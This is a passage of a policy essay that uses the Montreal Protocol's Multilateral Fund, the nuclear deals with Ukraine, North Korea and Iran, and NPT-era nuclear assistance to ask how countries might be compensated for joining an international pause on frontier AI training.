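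A hypothetical refrigerator factory spends $400,000 on new machinery, $20,000 on a licence and $30,000 on retraining. The substitute chemical adds $50,000 a year to its running costs. The fund covers this increase for two years, during which the new machinery saves $60,000 of electricity. The grant is $450,000 + $100,000 − $60,000, or $490,000. The list doesn't include the profits the factory might have made by expanding with CFCs, but the fund's Executive Committee can consider costs outside the list.

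### From application to payment

A recent example is a shrimp exporter in Ecuador whose refrigeration plant uses hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced earlier refrigerants. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate, so the parties added them to the Protocol in the Kigali Amendment of 2016.

To apply to the fund, a government normally works with an international agency to prepare a plan and an itemised budget. The fund sometimes pays for this preparation. Five of the 12 African projects that UNDP (2026), the UN's development agency, announced in July 2026 were preparation grants. The Executive Committee, which meets twice a year in Montreal, then examines the proposal. Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects* reports that in 2026 the committee approved the Ecuadorian conversion along with 42 other UNIDO projects.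 Together they cost $14 million, an average of about $330,000 each.

The money goes to the agency, which spends it on the approved work. Ecuador therefore gets a cold store that runs on a different refrigerant, not money its treasury could spend elsewhere. The grant frees up the exporter's own money only to the extent that the exporter would have paid for the conversion anyway. UNIDO says that in Brazil the grants have instead led manufacturers to convert additional product lines at their own expense, though it has an interest in reporting this.

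Grants for closing chemical plants leave recipients more freedom. Once the parties settle the amount, the country can choose how to use it to achieve the required cut in production, according to C2ES (2015), an American climate policy organisation. China put part of one such grant into a new plant making HFC-134a, a substitute refrigerant. Trellis reports that India received $82 million in 1999 to help it phase out CFCs. Four companies with 16% of world production shared the money, according to a presentation by CSE, an environmental research group in Delhi. They received an average of about $20 million each. This was closer to cash than the shrimp exporter's new cooling system, but the companies had to stop making CFCs in return.

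Some companies moved to HCFC-22, which does less damage to the ozone layer. Making it also produces HFC-23, a gas that CSE says warms the climate 12,000 times as much as carbon dioxide. The Protocol now restricts both, and the fund is paying for another round of conversions. Under current rules, set out by the Ozone Secretariat, companies that switched from the older chemicals to HFCs can claim again on the same terms as first-time applicants. An AI fund could have the same problem if it paid a company to replace large training runs with research into cheaper training methods, because governments might later need to stop those methods too.

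### What India and China wanted

India and China did not join the Protocol at first, and both made clear they would not join without money and technology. Both still used fairly small amounts of CFCs, but their use could have grown enough to undo much of the reduction made by other countries. The parties therefore gave the fund $160 million for its first three years and agreed to add up to $80 million as more countries joined, which in practice meant India and China. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

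*The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol*, a journal study, found that access to the fund was a major reason China ratified the Protocol. But the Protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined, so it is hard to say how much the money would have achieved without those restrictions.

Governments argued for longer about technology. India wanted its obligations to depend on receiving it, but private companies owned most of it, and rich countries' governments were reluctant to order them to share it. *The Montreal protocol must act to prevent global climate change* describes the resulting Article 10A as a requirement to transfer the best available substitutes on "fair and most favorable" terms. The treaty's wording is weaker, because it obliges governments only to take "every practicable step" towards that result.

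In return for accepting the weaker wording, India got an acknowledgement in Article 5 that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on receiving money and technology. A country that cannot comply because it has not received them may notify the Secretariat, and the parties must then decide what to do. This gave India a defence if the technology never came, but India still could not make a company supply it.

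Developing countries also gained equal voting power over the money. *Financing environmental policies in the South*, an analysis of the fund, calls this an almost revolutionary precedent in relations between rich and poor countries. A vote on the committee gives a government some protection against donors changing the terms later. New members would lack that protection under MIRI's draft.

### The refrigerant that its owners would not sell

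Indian companies soon tested the promise on technology when they sought to make HFC-134a, an important replacement for CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners. A few multinational companies controlled the technology. *A case of myopia?*, an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, says that these owners either asked for exorbitant prices or set conditions that Indian companies could not accept: a majority stake in a joint venture, or limits on exports. Companies such as DuPont, the American chemical manufacturer, did not want to create a competitor.

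Down To Earth's *The gas game* claims that the fund refused to pay for royalties and patents. This cannot be quite right as a description of the rules, because the official list includes both. The earlier article's claim that the fund would not cover *high* licensing costs is more plausible. Applicants were supposed to choose the most cost-effective option, and the Executive Committee had to agree to the amount. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VI/18* records that India and Malaysia proposed changes to the list in 1994 and that the parties asked a working group to examine them.

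An ordinary licence fee would not have covered the profit an owner expected to lose to a new competitor. Suppose an owner expects to lose $30 million in profit if an Indian company starts exporting, while the committee thinks $5 million is a fair fee. The owner will refuse $5 million but might accept more than $30 million, or a smaller fee with conditions that prevent the loss. A majority stake would give it a share of the new company's profits, and a limit on exports would protect its other markets.

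Other organisations think patents generally caused little trouble. *Cooling India with Less Warming* (2014), a report by the environmental policy institute IGSD, says that patents have historically not prevented developing countries from expanding production. Rich countries had to switch first, so patents had often expired by the time developing countries began switching. Owners also sometimes license a technology without charge, as the Japanese manufacturer Daikin did with HFC-32, another refrigerant. These points are compatible with the Indian complaint, because an expired patent does not help much with practical know-how, and a company that wanted to enter the market early could not wait for the patent to expire.

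The owners' refusal delayed Indian production of HFC-134a but did not prevent it, because SRF, an Indian chemical company, developed its own process. Cooling Post, a trade publication, dates that process to the mid-1990s. According to SRF, it became the country's only producer and later bought DuPont's business in pharmaceutical-grade HFC-134a.

This outcome was good for the ozone layer, since the world wanted India to make substitutes, but a similar outcome would undermine an AI pause. A country that fails to buy access to an advanced model may decide to train its own, which the agreement is supposed to prevent. More cash would not help if the model's owner still refused to sell. The governments leading the pause would have to persuade or compel the owner to sell before they offered access to anyone.

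### What the fund achieved

Donors have pledged $5.14 billion since 1991. By the end of 2025, the Executive Committee had approved $4.49 billion of this for projects, and agencies had received $3.90 billion. These figures come from the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, which also reports 10,584 approved projects in 144 countries up to June 2026, 86% of them complete. Approved funding averages about $425,000 per project. Apart from limited exemptions, developing countries have stopped using CFCs, halons and three other ozone-depleting substances, and the fund expects them to stop using HCFCs by 2030.

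The fund also claims to have avoided greenhouse gas emissions at a cost of $0.07 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. I would treat this number with caution.

The cost per tonne depends on an estimate that 51.1 billion tonnes were avoided between 1995 and 2021, but elsewhere the fund gives 2.2 billion tonnes for 1991 to 2021. The smaller number may be an annual rate. If it is the total, the cost would still be cheap, at about $1.60 per tonne. Both calculations attribute the whole reduction to the fund, although developing countries would probably have given up some of these chemicals anyway as the rest of the world stopped using them.

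Outside assessments are favourable overall but describe a slow start. Down To Earth's *The road ahead* reports that by the end of 1996, early projects had removed 20,487 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals against an expected 84,000, weighted by the damage they do. It attributes the shortfall to the time between approving a project and finishing it. Elizabeth DeSombre and Joanne Kauffman called the fund a "partial success story" in the title of their 1996 study.

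Paying factory by factory also left loopholes. If the fund pays one factory to give up CFCs while another expands, the country's total consumption may not fall. The study of China found that funding whole sectors worked far better because it closed major loopholes such as this. For AI, the equivalent would be to base payment on a country's total training activity, so that a company could not collect a grant for one data centre and move the work to another.

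Verification is imperfect even for gases that anyone can measure in the air. In November 2026 the parties were still discussing why observed HFC-23 emissions did not match reported ones, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Secret training runs leave no such trace in the air, so an AI fund would have to rely much more on inspections.

Donors have also become less generous. An expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding*. The parties agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that the previous three-year budget was a record $965 million. The leftover money suggests that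 slow spending was part of the reason for the smaller budget, and the Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) had already criticised the fund for spending slowly. Even so, a country takes a risk if it accepts a permanent restriction in return for funding that donors renegotiate every three years.

### Which AI costs would have an invoice

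Some researchers doubt that other treaties can copy the Protocol. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, credits much of its success to the bargain over money and technology, but rejects it as a general model. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, calls the treaty's record "remarkably particular". AI is also clearly a larger industry than CFCs were. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about MIRI's treaty, contrasts a CFC market of around $10 billion with Nvidia's stock-market value of $4 trillion, though this overstates the gap because it compares a market's sales with a company's value.

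A more serious problem for this form of payment is that frontier AI has no substitute. A factory that gave up CFCs could keep making refrigerators, and the fund paid the difference in cost. India and China were also giving up future growth in CFC use, but they could still have refrigerators. A country that gives up future AI models cannot buy another product that does the same things.

Several costs of a pause would still fit the fund's categories fairly well:

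| Cost on the fund's list | Nearest equivalent in an AI pause | How to document it |
|---|---|---|
| Converting a plant | Moving chips to a monitored site and fitting monitoring equipment | Contractors' bills |
| Retraining staff | Preparing engineers for work that the pause allows | Course fees and wages |
| Idle or retired equipment | Training hardware with no other profitable use | Purchase records, less any resale or rental income |
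| Importing substitutes | Paying for existing models after cancelling a national one | Suppliers' bills, less the money saved |
| Technical assistance | Setting up an agency to register and inspect large clusters | The agency's budget |
| No entry | Growth expected from models that nobody will now train | A forecast |

Payments for idle equipment would need a cut-off date, which the Protocol's list also allows for. Without one, investors could build a data centre just to claim compensation for closing it. The fund should also be careful about paying to "convert" a cluster from training to inference, because the owner may only need to change the software and could change it back later. Monitoring equipment would be a better use of the grant.

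These categories would direct most of the money to countries that already have chips. The Multilateral Fund has similarly given $3.71 billion to larger users of the chemicals and $350 million to countries that used very little. That is reasonable when a country with few factories has little to convert. But a country with no data centres could lose a great deal of future growth in a pause, and it could claim little from an AI fund beyond the cost of an inspection agency and some subscriptions to existing models. Donors could instead pay it by a formula, such as a fixed sum per inhabitant, but that would be a cash transfer unless they restricted what the country could buy with it.

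## Fuel, reactors and cash in the nuclear deals with Ukraine, North Korea and Iran

Governments trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have faced the same choice between goods and money, with much more to lose if a payment was diverted. The 1994 deals offered Ukraine and North Korea mainly energy, while the 2015 deal mainly gave Iran access to money.

### Ukraine's warheads for reactor fuel

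When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine, for missiles and bombers that could reach the United States, along with about 2,500 smaller tactical warheads. According to Pifer's *The Trilateral Process* (2011), a history by a former American ambassador to Ukraine, the Ukrainian government was willing to give up the warheads in return for security promises, help with the cost of dismantling the missiles, and payment for the warheads' highly enriched uranium, which can be diluted into fuel for power stations. The uranium was fairly easy to value because it had a market price.

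American officials first suggested that Russia pay by cancelling some of Ukraine's gas debt, but the Russians preferred to send fuel. Under the resulting formula, Ukraine would get fuel rods containing as much uranium as the warheads could yield, minus a deduction for the cost of diluting it and making the rods.

The American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents signed the deal in Moscow in January 1994. Its annex, published in the National Security Archive's *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994), set out a first exchange in which, within ten months, Russia would deliver fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium and Ukraine would hand over at least 200 warheads. Each of Ukraine's large reactors uses very roughly 20 to 25 tons of fresh fuel a year, so this first batch would have kept four or five of them running for a year.

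Fuel suited Ukraine because it already had the power stations and badly needed the electricity. Rolling blackouts hit the whole country in the early 1990s, according to Reader Supported News' *30 Years Ago Today, Ukraine Traded Nuclear Arms for Security Assurances*. Ukraine would have had to buy fuel anyway, so most of what it received was probably worth close to the market price to it. Fuel also suited Russia, which had plenty of uranium and very little money. Its atomic energy ministry could not afford to start making the fuel rods until the United States advanced it $60 million against a separate contract to buy Russian uranium.

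The two sides delivered at the same time, on monthly schedules they agreed in February 1994. Ukraine sent the first 60 warheads in March and complained that the fuel was slow to arrive. Fuel was arriving by April, and an early train carried 120 fuel assemblies for the Chernobyl power station, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Fuels Chernobyl*. Small delays and complaints continued, but each government could see within weeks whether the other was keeping to the schedule, and could hold back its next train if it wasn't. The last warheads left on 31 May 1996, a day before the deadline.

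Ukraine did much worse with its tactical warheads. It had sent them all to Russia by May 1992, before agreeing on a price, and then spent four years trying to get paid. Russia eventually agreed to cancel debt that American officials thought it had no real prospect of collecting, so the concession cost it little. A write-off was also easy to keep quiet. Russia feared that other former Soviet republics would demand the same, so President Yeltsin put the promise in a private letter.

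In May 1996 Russia and Ukraine agreed in principle to write off $450 million of Ukraine's energy debt of about $4 billion. But they had signed nothing, and some Ukrainian officials thought Russia was linking the write-off to naval bases in Sevastopol, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine May Get Compensation for Tactical Nuclear Warheads*. The dispute nearly stopped the final shipments of strategic warheads. Ukraine was lucky to still have those warheads, because it had nothing else left to bargain with.

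Later in the decade Ukraine also sold Russia some of the bombers. *Ukraine Bomber Decommissioning* (2021), published by the American nonproliferation organisation NTI, records that Russia took 11 heavy bombers and 581 cruise missiles in exchange for cancelling $285 million of Ukraine's gas debt.

Payment in fuel left Ukraine dependent on its supplier. In 2001 the chairman of the Ukrainian parliament's energy committee complained that Russia had considerable influence over the country as its only source of nuclear fuel. NTI's *Ukraine Nuclear Fuel Cycle Chronology*, which summarises his article, also describes a plan for a fund that would develop a Ukrainian fuel industry using part of the income from electricity made with the warhead fuel, about $800 million. The fund received only a fraction of that, partly because the currency lost so much value. In the first five months of 2000, Ukrainian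 power stations reportedly lost 3.7 billion kilowatt-hours of output to fuel shortages, though the deputy prime minister denied that shortages had shut any reactors down.

The security assurances fared worst. Russia, the United States and Britain promised in Budapest in December 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia broke that promise by annexing Crimea in 2014 and launching a full-scale invasion in 2022. The fuel was one-off compensation that Ukraine could count as it arrived, but the assurances had value only if Russia kept them indefinitely, even after Ukraine had nothing left to withhold.

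Fuel helped settle the terms on which Ukraine gave up its warheads, but Ukraine had more or less decided to give them up for other reasons. Ukrainian officers had told their government that keeping a nuclear force would cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions, and that many of the warheads and missiles would reach the end of their service life by the late 1990s. Kyiv also wanted good relations with the West, which it could not have had as a nuclear power. The Belfer Center's *Budapest Memorandum at 25*, a report on a conference that included several of the negotiators, calls payment for the uranium important but says that security concerns were central from the start.

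### North Korea's oil and unfinished reactors

North Korea was a harder case because it was still building its programme. In October 1994, after an 18-month crisis, it signed the Agreed Framework with the United States. It agreed to stop operating and building reactors that Americans suspected were for making bomb plutonium, and eventually to dismantle them. In return, it would get two reactors of a less dangerous type, and fuel oil until they were ready, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. KEDO, an international consortium that the United States set up mainly with South Korea and Japan, would supply both.

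Each new reactor would produce 1,000 megawatts, and the target date for finishing them was 2003. According to NTI, the schedule for oil deliveries was 150,000 tons by October 1995, then 500,000 tons a year until the first reactor was complete.

The text of the agreement, reproduced by NTI (2021), describes the oil as compensation for energy that North Korea would lose through the freeze. A rough calculation supports this. North Korea had one 5-megawatt reactor and was building two more, of 50 and 200 megawatts. Running most of the year, all three would have generated about 1.9 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, which is about what a power station would produce by burning 500,000 tons of heavy oil. But only the smallest reactor was working in 1994, so nearly all of the oil replaced electricity that North Korea had not yet begun to produce. The oil therefore compensated for lost growth,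 which the Multilateral Fund's list of costs did not include. Negotiators could calculate this loss because they knew the capacity of the unfinished reactors, but they would have no such figure for a country's future gains from AI.

The heavy fuel oil and reactors offered to North Korea were both hard to misuse. Heavy fuel oil is a thick residue that power stations and factory boilers can burn but cars, tanks and aircraft cannot. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* described the new reactors, which would be cooled by ordinary water, as "less useful for obtaining weapons grade material". They would also run on enriched fuel that North Korea would have to import. North Korea had asked for reactors of this type. A large cash payment to its government would have been very hard to get through Congress.

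The reactors promised to North Korea were less useful for making weapons, but they would still have made some plutonium, as any uranium-fuelled reactor does. North Korea also diverted some of the first oil shipment to industrial users, reportedly including a steelworks, and the two sides then agreed to fit meters at the sites that received the oil. The diversion was fairly harmless, but it suggests that a donor of computing time should expect to meter that too.

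Oil deliveries continued until late 2002 and totaled roughly 3.5 million tons, though they were often late because Congress was slow to fund them. The reactor project went much worse. KEDO signed the supply contract in December 1995 and broke ground in 1997, but it did not pour the first concrete for the reactor buildings until August 2002. It also had to negotiate 14 protocols with North Korea. The consortium suspended construction in late 2003 and abandoned it in 2006, after spending around $1.5 billion on a project that was about a third complete. North Korea refused to let KEDO remove its vehicles and cranes.

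The oil was supposed to make delay bearable, and it probably did for a while, but it gave the consortium little reason to hurry. The reactors were estimated to cost $4.6 billion. At an illustrative interest rate of 5%, delaying that spending for a year was worth $230 million, while a year's oil cost the United States less than $100 million. A better contract would have raised the interim payment each year the reactors were late.

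### Why the North Korean deal collapsed

Officials in George W. Bush's administration blamed North Korean cheating. In October 2002 they confronted North Korea with evidence that it had a secret programme to enrich uranium, a route to a bomb that did not need the frozen reactors. They said the North Koreans admitted it, which North Korea later denied. KEDO stopped the oil shipments in November. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, restarted its reactor and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

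North Korea and some American critics of the administration pointed instead to broken promises. The reactors were years behind schedule. The United States and North Korea had also agreed to reduce trade barriers and open liaison offices in each other's capitals, but the United States did not significantly ease sanctions until 2000, and neither country ever opened an office. On this view, North Korea kept a secret programme in case the United States never delivered what it had promised.

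A third explanation is that the new administration disliked the deal and took the first good opportunity to end it. Joel Wit, who coordinated the agreement at the State Department from 1995 to 2000, has said the United States knew about the uranium cheating from 1998. If so, the previous administration tolerated the cheating for years rather than give up the freeze on plutonium. Bush's officials could reply that the evidence was much stronger by 2002, when American intelligence concluded that North Korea was working on a full-scale plant.

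The timing suggests that slow delivery does not fully explain North Korea's secret programme. Most accounts date the programme to the mid or late 1990s, well before the reactors missed their 2003 target. But the delay could easily have convinced North Korea to continue it. A foreign government cannot easily tell whether a power station is late because of engineering trouble or because the other side never intended to finish it. This project faced practical obstacles, and some politicians in Washington openly hoped it would fail.

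An unfinished reactor also produces no electricity, so North Korea gained nothing from the $1.5 billion. Half of a cash payment would still have been worth half the full amount. A data centre promised to a country for joining an AI pause would have the same weakness, since it takes years to build and is worth little until it opens. Computing time in somebody else's data centre could start within days.

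### Iran's money

Iran agreed with six world powers in July 2015 to limit how much uranium it enriched, and to what level, in exchange for relief from sanctions. When the relief took effect in January 2016, Iran could again sell oil freely and use money that had been stuck in foreign banks. Most of this money was Iran's own oil revenue, not a payment from the United States as some critics suggested, and the usable amount was less than the $100 billion or more they cited. Jacob Lew, the US Treasury secretary, estimated that Iran could use only about $50 billion, because it had already committed much of the rest or could not recover it. The governor of Iran's central bank put the figure at about $32 billion.

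The United States also paid Iran $1.7 billion that month and in the weeks after. The Shah's government had deposited money in the 1970s to buy American weapons, and after the 1979 revolution the United States never delivered some of them. Iran had been seeking the money through a tribunal in The Hague. The settlement returned $400 million of the original deposit plus $1.3 billion in interest. The payment was therefore legally separate from the nuclear agreement, though it came at the same time and helped relations.

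American officials flew the first $400 million to Iran in euros, Swiss francs and other currencies, as cash, because sanctions had cut Iran off from normal banking with the United States. Iran freed several American prisoners the same weekend, and the State Department later acknowledged that it had held back the cash until the prisoners were on their way. Opponents called the payment a ransom, while the Obama administration said it owed the money anyway and would probably have lost more by fighting the case to the end. The pallets of banknotes looked bad, and probably did more damage to the agreement's reputation in America than the much larger sums in bank accounts.

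The serious objection was that Iran could spend any of this money on weapons or armed groups abroad. John Kerry, the secretary of state, conceded in January 2016 that some would end up with Iran's Revolutionary Guards or groups that the United States considers terrorist. The administration argued that Iran would spend most of the money at home because its domestic needs, which Lew put at more than half a trillion dollars, were far larger.

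Information about the spending is patchy. John Brennan, the CIA's director, said in mid-2016 that the money coming into Iran was supporting its currency, funding government departments and building infrastructure. But Bloomberg columnist Eli Lake reported that June that Iran's budget also set aside up to $1.7 billion from legal settlements like this one for the armed forces. Nobody outside Iran can trace individual banknotes, and tracing them would reveal little about the effect on military spending, because oil money spent on roads frees tax revenue for missiles.

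Little evidence suggests that Iran spent the money on forbidden nuclear work while the agreement held. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was observing the main limits, and it began openly exceeding them only in 2019, a year after Donald Trump took the United States out of the agreement. The cash may well have strengthened Iran's conventional forces and its allies, which the agreement did not restrict. Under an AI pause, inspectors might be able to stop a country from spending its compensation on a secret training run, but they could not stop it from buying drones with the money unless the agreement covered drones too.

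### Whether a payer can stop a payment or take it back

The three deals offer a rough comparison of how much control each kind of payment leaves with the payer:

| Payment | Can the payer stop it part-way? | Can the payer recover it? | Could it feed the forbidden programme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel | Yes, at the next shipment | Not after use | Only with an enrichment or reprocessing plant |
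| Heavy fuel oil | Yes, at the next shipment | Not after use | Hardly |
| Two power reactors | Yes, until they are finished | No, but it can withhold fuel and parts | Somewhat, through plutonium in used fuel |
| Debt relief | Yes, until both sides sign | Only by reviving the debt | Indirectly, by freeing money |
| Money released at once | No | No | Yes, if someone will sell the means |
| Money released in instalments | Yes, at the next instalment | No | Yes, if someone will sell the means |

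How easily a payment can be stopped depends more on its schedule than on whether it is made in goods or cash. Under an interim agreement with Iran in 2014, the six powers released $4.2 billion in eight instalments over about six months. Two of the instalments depended on Iran's progress in diluting its more highly enriched uranium. The instalments were about as easy to control as the trainloads of fuel for Ukraine, and simpler to administer.

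Payers can also restrict what money is spent on if they keep control of the account. In 2023 the United States let $6 billion of Iranian money move from South Korea to Qatar, where Iran could use it only for food, medicine and similar goods. After Hamas attacked Israel that October, American and Qatari officials agreed not to let Iran draw on it. Iran presumably now values money held in an account it doesn't control at less than the full amount.

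The payers could take back hardly any of what they gave. Ukraine's reactors burned the fuel, North Korea burned the oil, and Iran spent the money it withdrew. Goods gave the payer more leverage afterwards if they needed continuing supplies, as the reactors promised to North Korea would have. Access to an AI model on its owner's computers also gives the owner this leverage, but a copy of the weights does not.

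Cutting off a benefit is also less useful if the recipient can restart what it gave up. North Korea ended its nuclear freeze within weeks of KEDO cutting off its oil. Ukraine could not restart anything, because its warheads were in Russia. A country in an AI pause would be closer to North Korea's position, since it would still have its engineers and possibly its chips. Before cutting off computing time, the provider would want to be sure that this would bring the country back into compliance rather than end the agreement.

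The Agreed Framework and the Iranian agreement both broke down after an American president who thought his predecessor had made a bad bargain took office, and the form of payment had little to do with that political change. But it did affect who lost more. Iran kept the money it had already withdrawn, while North Korea never got the reactors, which were the larger part of what it had been promised. A government that doubts whether the next president will honour an AI pause therefore has good reason to ask for money early, and the payers have equally good reason to offer benefits that arrive monthly.

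## Peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for giving up the bomb

Ukraine, North Korea and Iran each negotiated their own terms, but most countries that renounced nuclear weapons accepted the standard terms of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire the bomb and lets inspectors check its nuclear material. In return, Article IV confirms each member's "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and members with the technology promise to help those without it, especially developing countries. The nuclear-armed members also promised to negotiate about disarmament.

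Article IV promises compensation in kind but doesn't specify a quantity, price or date. A country that thinks it has received too little help can therefore complain, but it has no specified amount to claim.

### What Atoms for Peace delivered

The idea predates the treaty, going back to December 1953, when President Eisenhower proposed that countries with nuclear technology share it for peaceful use. The policy became known as Atoms for Peace. Over the next two decades the United States supplied dozens of countries with research reactors, enriched uranium to fuel them and places for their scientists in American laboratories. The Soviet Union did much the same for its allies. Generosity was part of the motive, but a 1957 American government report argued that leading the world in peaceful nuclear technology would help get other countries to accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting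 that show whether anyone has diverted nuclear material.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out those inspections and also runs a technical cooperation programme. Much of the programme has little to do with electricity. It helps hospitals set up radiotherapy, plant breeders develop hardier crops and hydrologists trace groundwater. In the 1990s it helped wipe out the tsetse fly in Zanzibar by releasing males sterilised with radiation. None of this work brings a country noticeably closer to a bomb, and a poor country may well value it more than a reactor it has no grid to connect to.

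Developing countries have long complained that the programme depends on voluntary contributions, while members have to pay for inspections through the agency's regular budget. They also object that a country can belong to the IAEA and receive its help without joining the NPT, as Pakistan does. Because countries outside the treaty can get this help too, it gives them little reason to join, and the same is true of rented chips under MIRI's draft.

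### India's supplied reactor

Canada agreed in 1956 to give India a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States supplied the heavy water for it. India promised both countries that it would use the reactor and heavy water only for peaceful purposes, but the agreements gave inspectors no right to check. The reactor started up in 1960. India then built its own plant to separate plutonium from the used fuel, and on 18 May 1974 it exploded a device made with plutonium from CIRUS. The government called this a peaceful nuclear explosion, so by its own account it had kept its promise. India had never joined the NPT, so the test did not violate that treaty either.

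Canada cut off nuclear cooperation, and the main exporting countries began to agree on common rules through what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Canada had been helping India build two power reactors in Rajasthan, and the cut-off delayed the second by years. India still finished it and went on to build more reactors of the same type. Canada could withhold parts and fuel, but it couldn't take back what Indian engineers had learned from working on the earlier reactors.

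### Whether civilian help spreads weapons

India is one case, and a memorable one. Political scientists have spent years arguing over whether it is typical.

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, argued that peaceful nuclear assistance contributes to the spread of nuclear weapons. He examined more than 2,000 bilateral civilian cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, and found that countries receiving help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they also faced security threats. This held even for help that most people consider innocuous, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. Fuhrmann concluded that no form of nuclear assistance is proliferation-proof. In 2014 Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow reported a similar link for IAEA technical cooperation, but only for projects concerning the fuel cycle, the processes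 that turn uranium into fuel and deal with it after use, and not for projects such as radiotherapy or tsetse fly control.

Matthew Kroenig counted a much narrower range of nuclear help, which he called sensitive assistance: help with designing or building a weapon, the supply of a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help with a plant for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. He excluded power reactors and scientific exchanges. By his coding, 12 countries received sensitive assistance between 1958 and 1997. In data on all states from 1945 to 2000, receiving it multiplied the risk of acquiring nuclear weapons by about eight, after adjusting for wealth, industry, alliances and other factors.

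In Kroenig's cases, some recipients also passed the technology on to other countries. The Soviet Union helped China with enrichment and plutonium separation from 1958. China later helped Pakistan, and Pakistani suppliers helped Iran, Libya and North Korea. The Soviet Union presumably planned none of this. The original supplier's assessment of the first recipient is therefore much less reassuring.

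All such results face a selection problem. Countries that want a bomb have an extra reason to seek nuclear help, so a link between help and weapons could exist even if the help changes nothing. Suppose 10 countries out of 100 want a bomb, and 8 of them obtain civilian help, as do 22 of the other 90. Suppose also that half of the countries that want a bomb start a weapons programme, with or without help, and no others do. Then 4 of the 30 recipients (13%) start a programme, compared with 1 of the 70 other countries (1.4%). Recipients are about nine times as likely to start one, although the help had no effect.

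Selection can also hide a real effect, because cautious suppliers refuse the most worrying customers. Kroenig tried to correct for selection by matching each recipient with similar countries that received nothing, and by repeating the analysis using only countries that already had weapons programmes. Among those, sensitive assistance still more than quadrupled the risk of success. This estimate is more convincing because all of the countries wanted a bomb. However, it covers only 18 countries, and suppliers may have preferred to help those that looked likely to succeed.

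Four critics, including Kroenig, responded to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). Hymans (2011) went further and argued that civilian cooperation often slows a developing country's progress towards a weapon. For example, scientists who train abroad may find better jobs there and stay.

### What happened in countries with power reactors

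The most detailed reply is Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). It tests a slightly different claim from Fuhrmann's, that having a nuclear power programme makes a country more likely to seek weapons. The difference matters because more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a power reactor.

Miller compared each country in each year from 1954 to 2000:

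| Country's situation that year | Chance of starting a weapons programme the next year |
|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 0.20% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 0.51% |

With reactors under construction included, the risk of a weapons programme is two and a half times as high in countries with a power programme. But the 0.51% rate represents only four weapons programmes in 780 observations, and a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised, which itself makes a weapons programme easier. Once Miller adjusted for these differences, the odds were 1.4 times as high with a power programme, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The odds were 7.24 times as high with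 a strong industrial base. In seven of his nine main models, the estimated effect of nuclear power was negative.

These figures come from too few cases to rule out a moderate effect in either direction, and Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited statistical power. The list of countries is perhaps more persuasive than the regressions. Twenty-eight countries, including Japan, Sweden and Ukraine, had nuclear power programmes and never pursued a bomb. Only Argentina had a working power reactor before it started a weapons programme, and scholars disagree about whether it ever wanted a weapon.

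His results on finishing a bomb are less robust. Of the countries that sought a bomb after 1954, four of the nine with a power programme succeeded, compared with three of the eight without one. North Korea is hard to classify, because the only power reactors anyone began building there were those promised in the Agreed Framework. Counting it as having a power programme changes the success rates to 50% for countries with a programme and about 29% for those without.

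Miller's explanation is that reactors give a bomb-maker technical help but also bring political restraints that offset it. Foreign suppliers and inspectors visit a power programme regularly, and intelligence agencies know where to look. Sanctions also become more painful, because most countries with nuclear power rely on imported fuel that suppliers could stop. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. A government that wanted to hide a bomb might do better without power reactors. In 1983 the CIA judged that Iraq's chances of a weapon depended on getting a large foreign reactor, preferably for power, but Iraq went on to acquire enrichment technology largely unnoticed.

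The studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Almost everyone would agree that what Kroenig calls sensitive assistance is dangerous, and Miller approves of how the United States wholly or partly blocked sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to five countries in the 1970s. The studies disagree about ordinary help, such as a power reactor or a course in nuclear engineering. Fuhrmann's data suggest that it adds some risk, while Miller's suggest that the risk is small when the recipient stays under inspection and depends on foreign fuel. A supplier who believes Miller should therefore insist on both conditions.

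### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

A country that depends on foreign fuel also has a good reason to want its own enrichment plant. But the machines that make fuel for a power station can also make material for a bomb if they run the uranium through more stages. From about 2003, several governments and the head of the IAEA proposed ways to guarantee fuel supplies so that no country would need its own plant. The IAEA's board approved a bank of low-enriched uranium in December 2010. The bank opened in 2017 at a metals plant in Oskemen, in eastern Kazakhstan, and received its uranium in late 2019.

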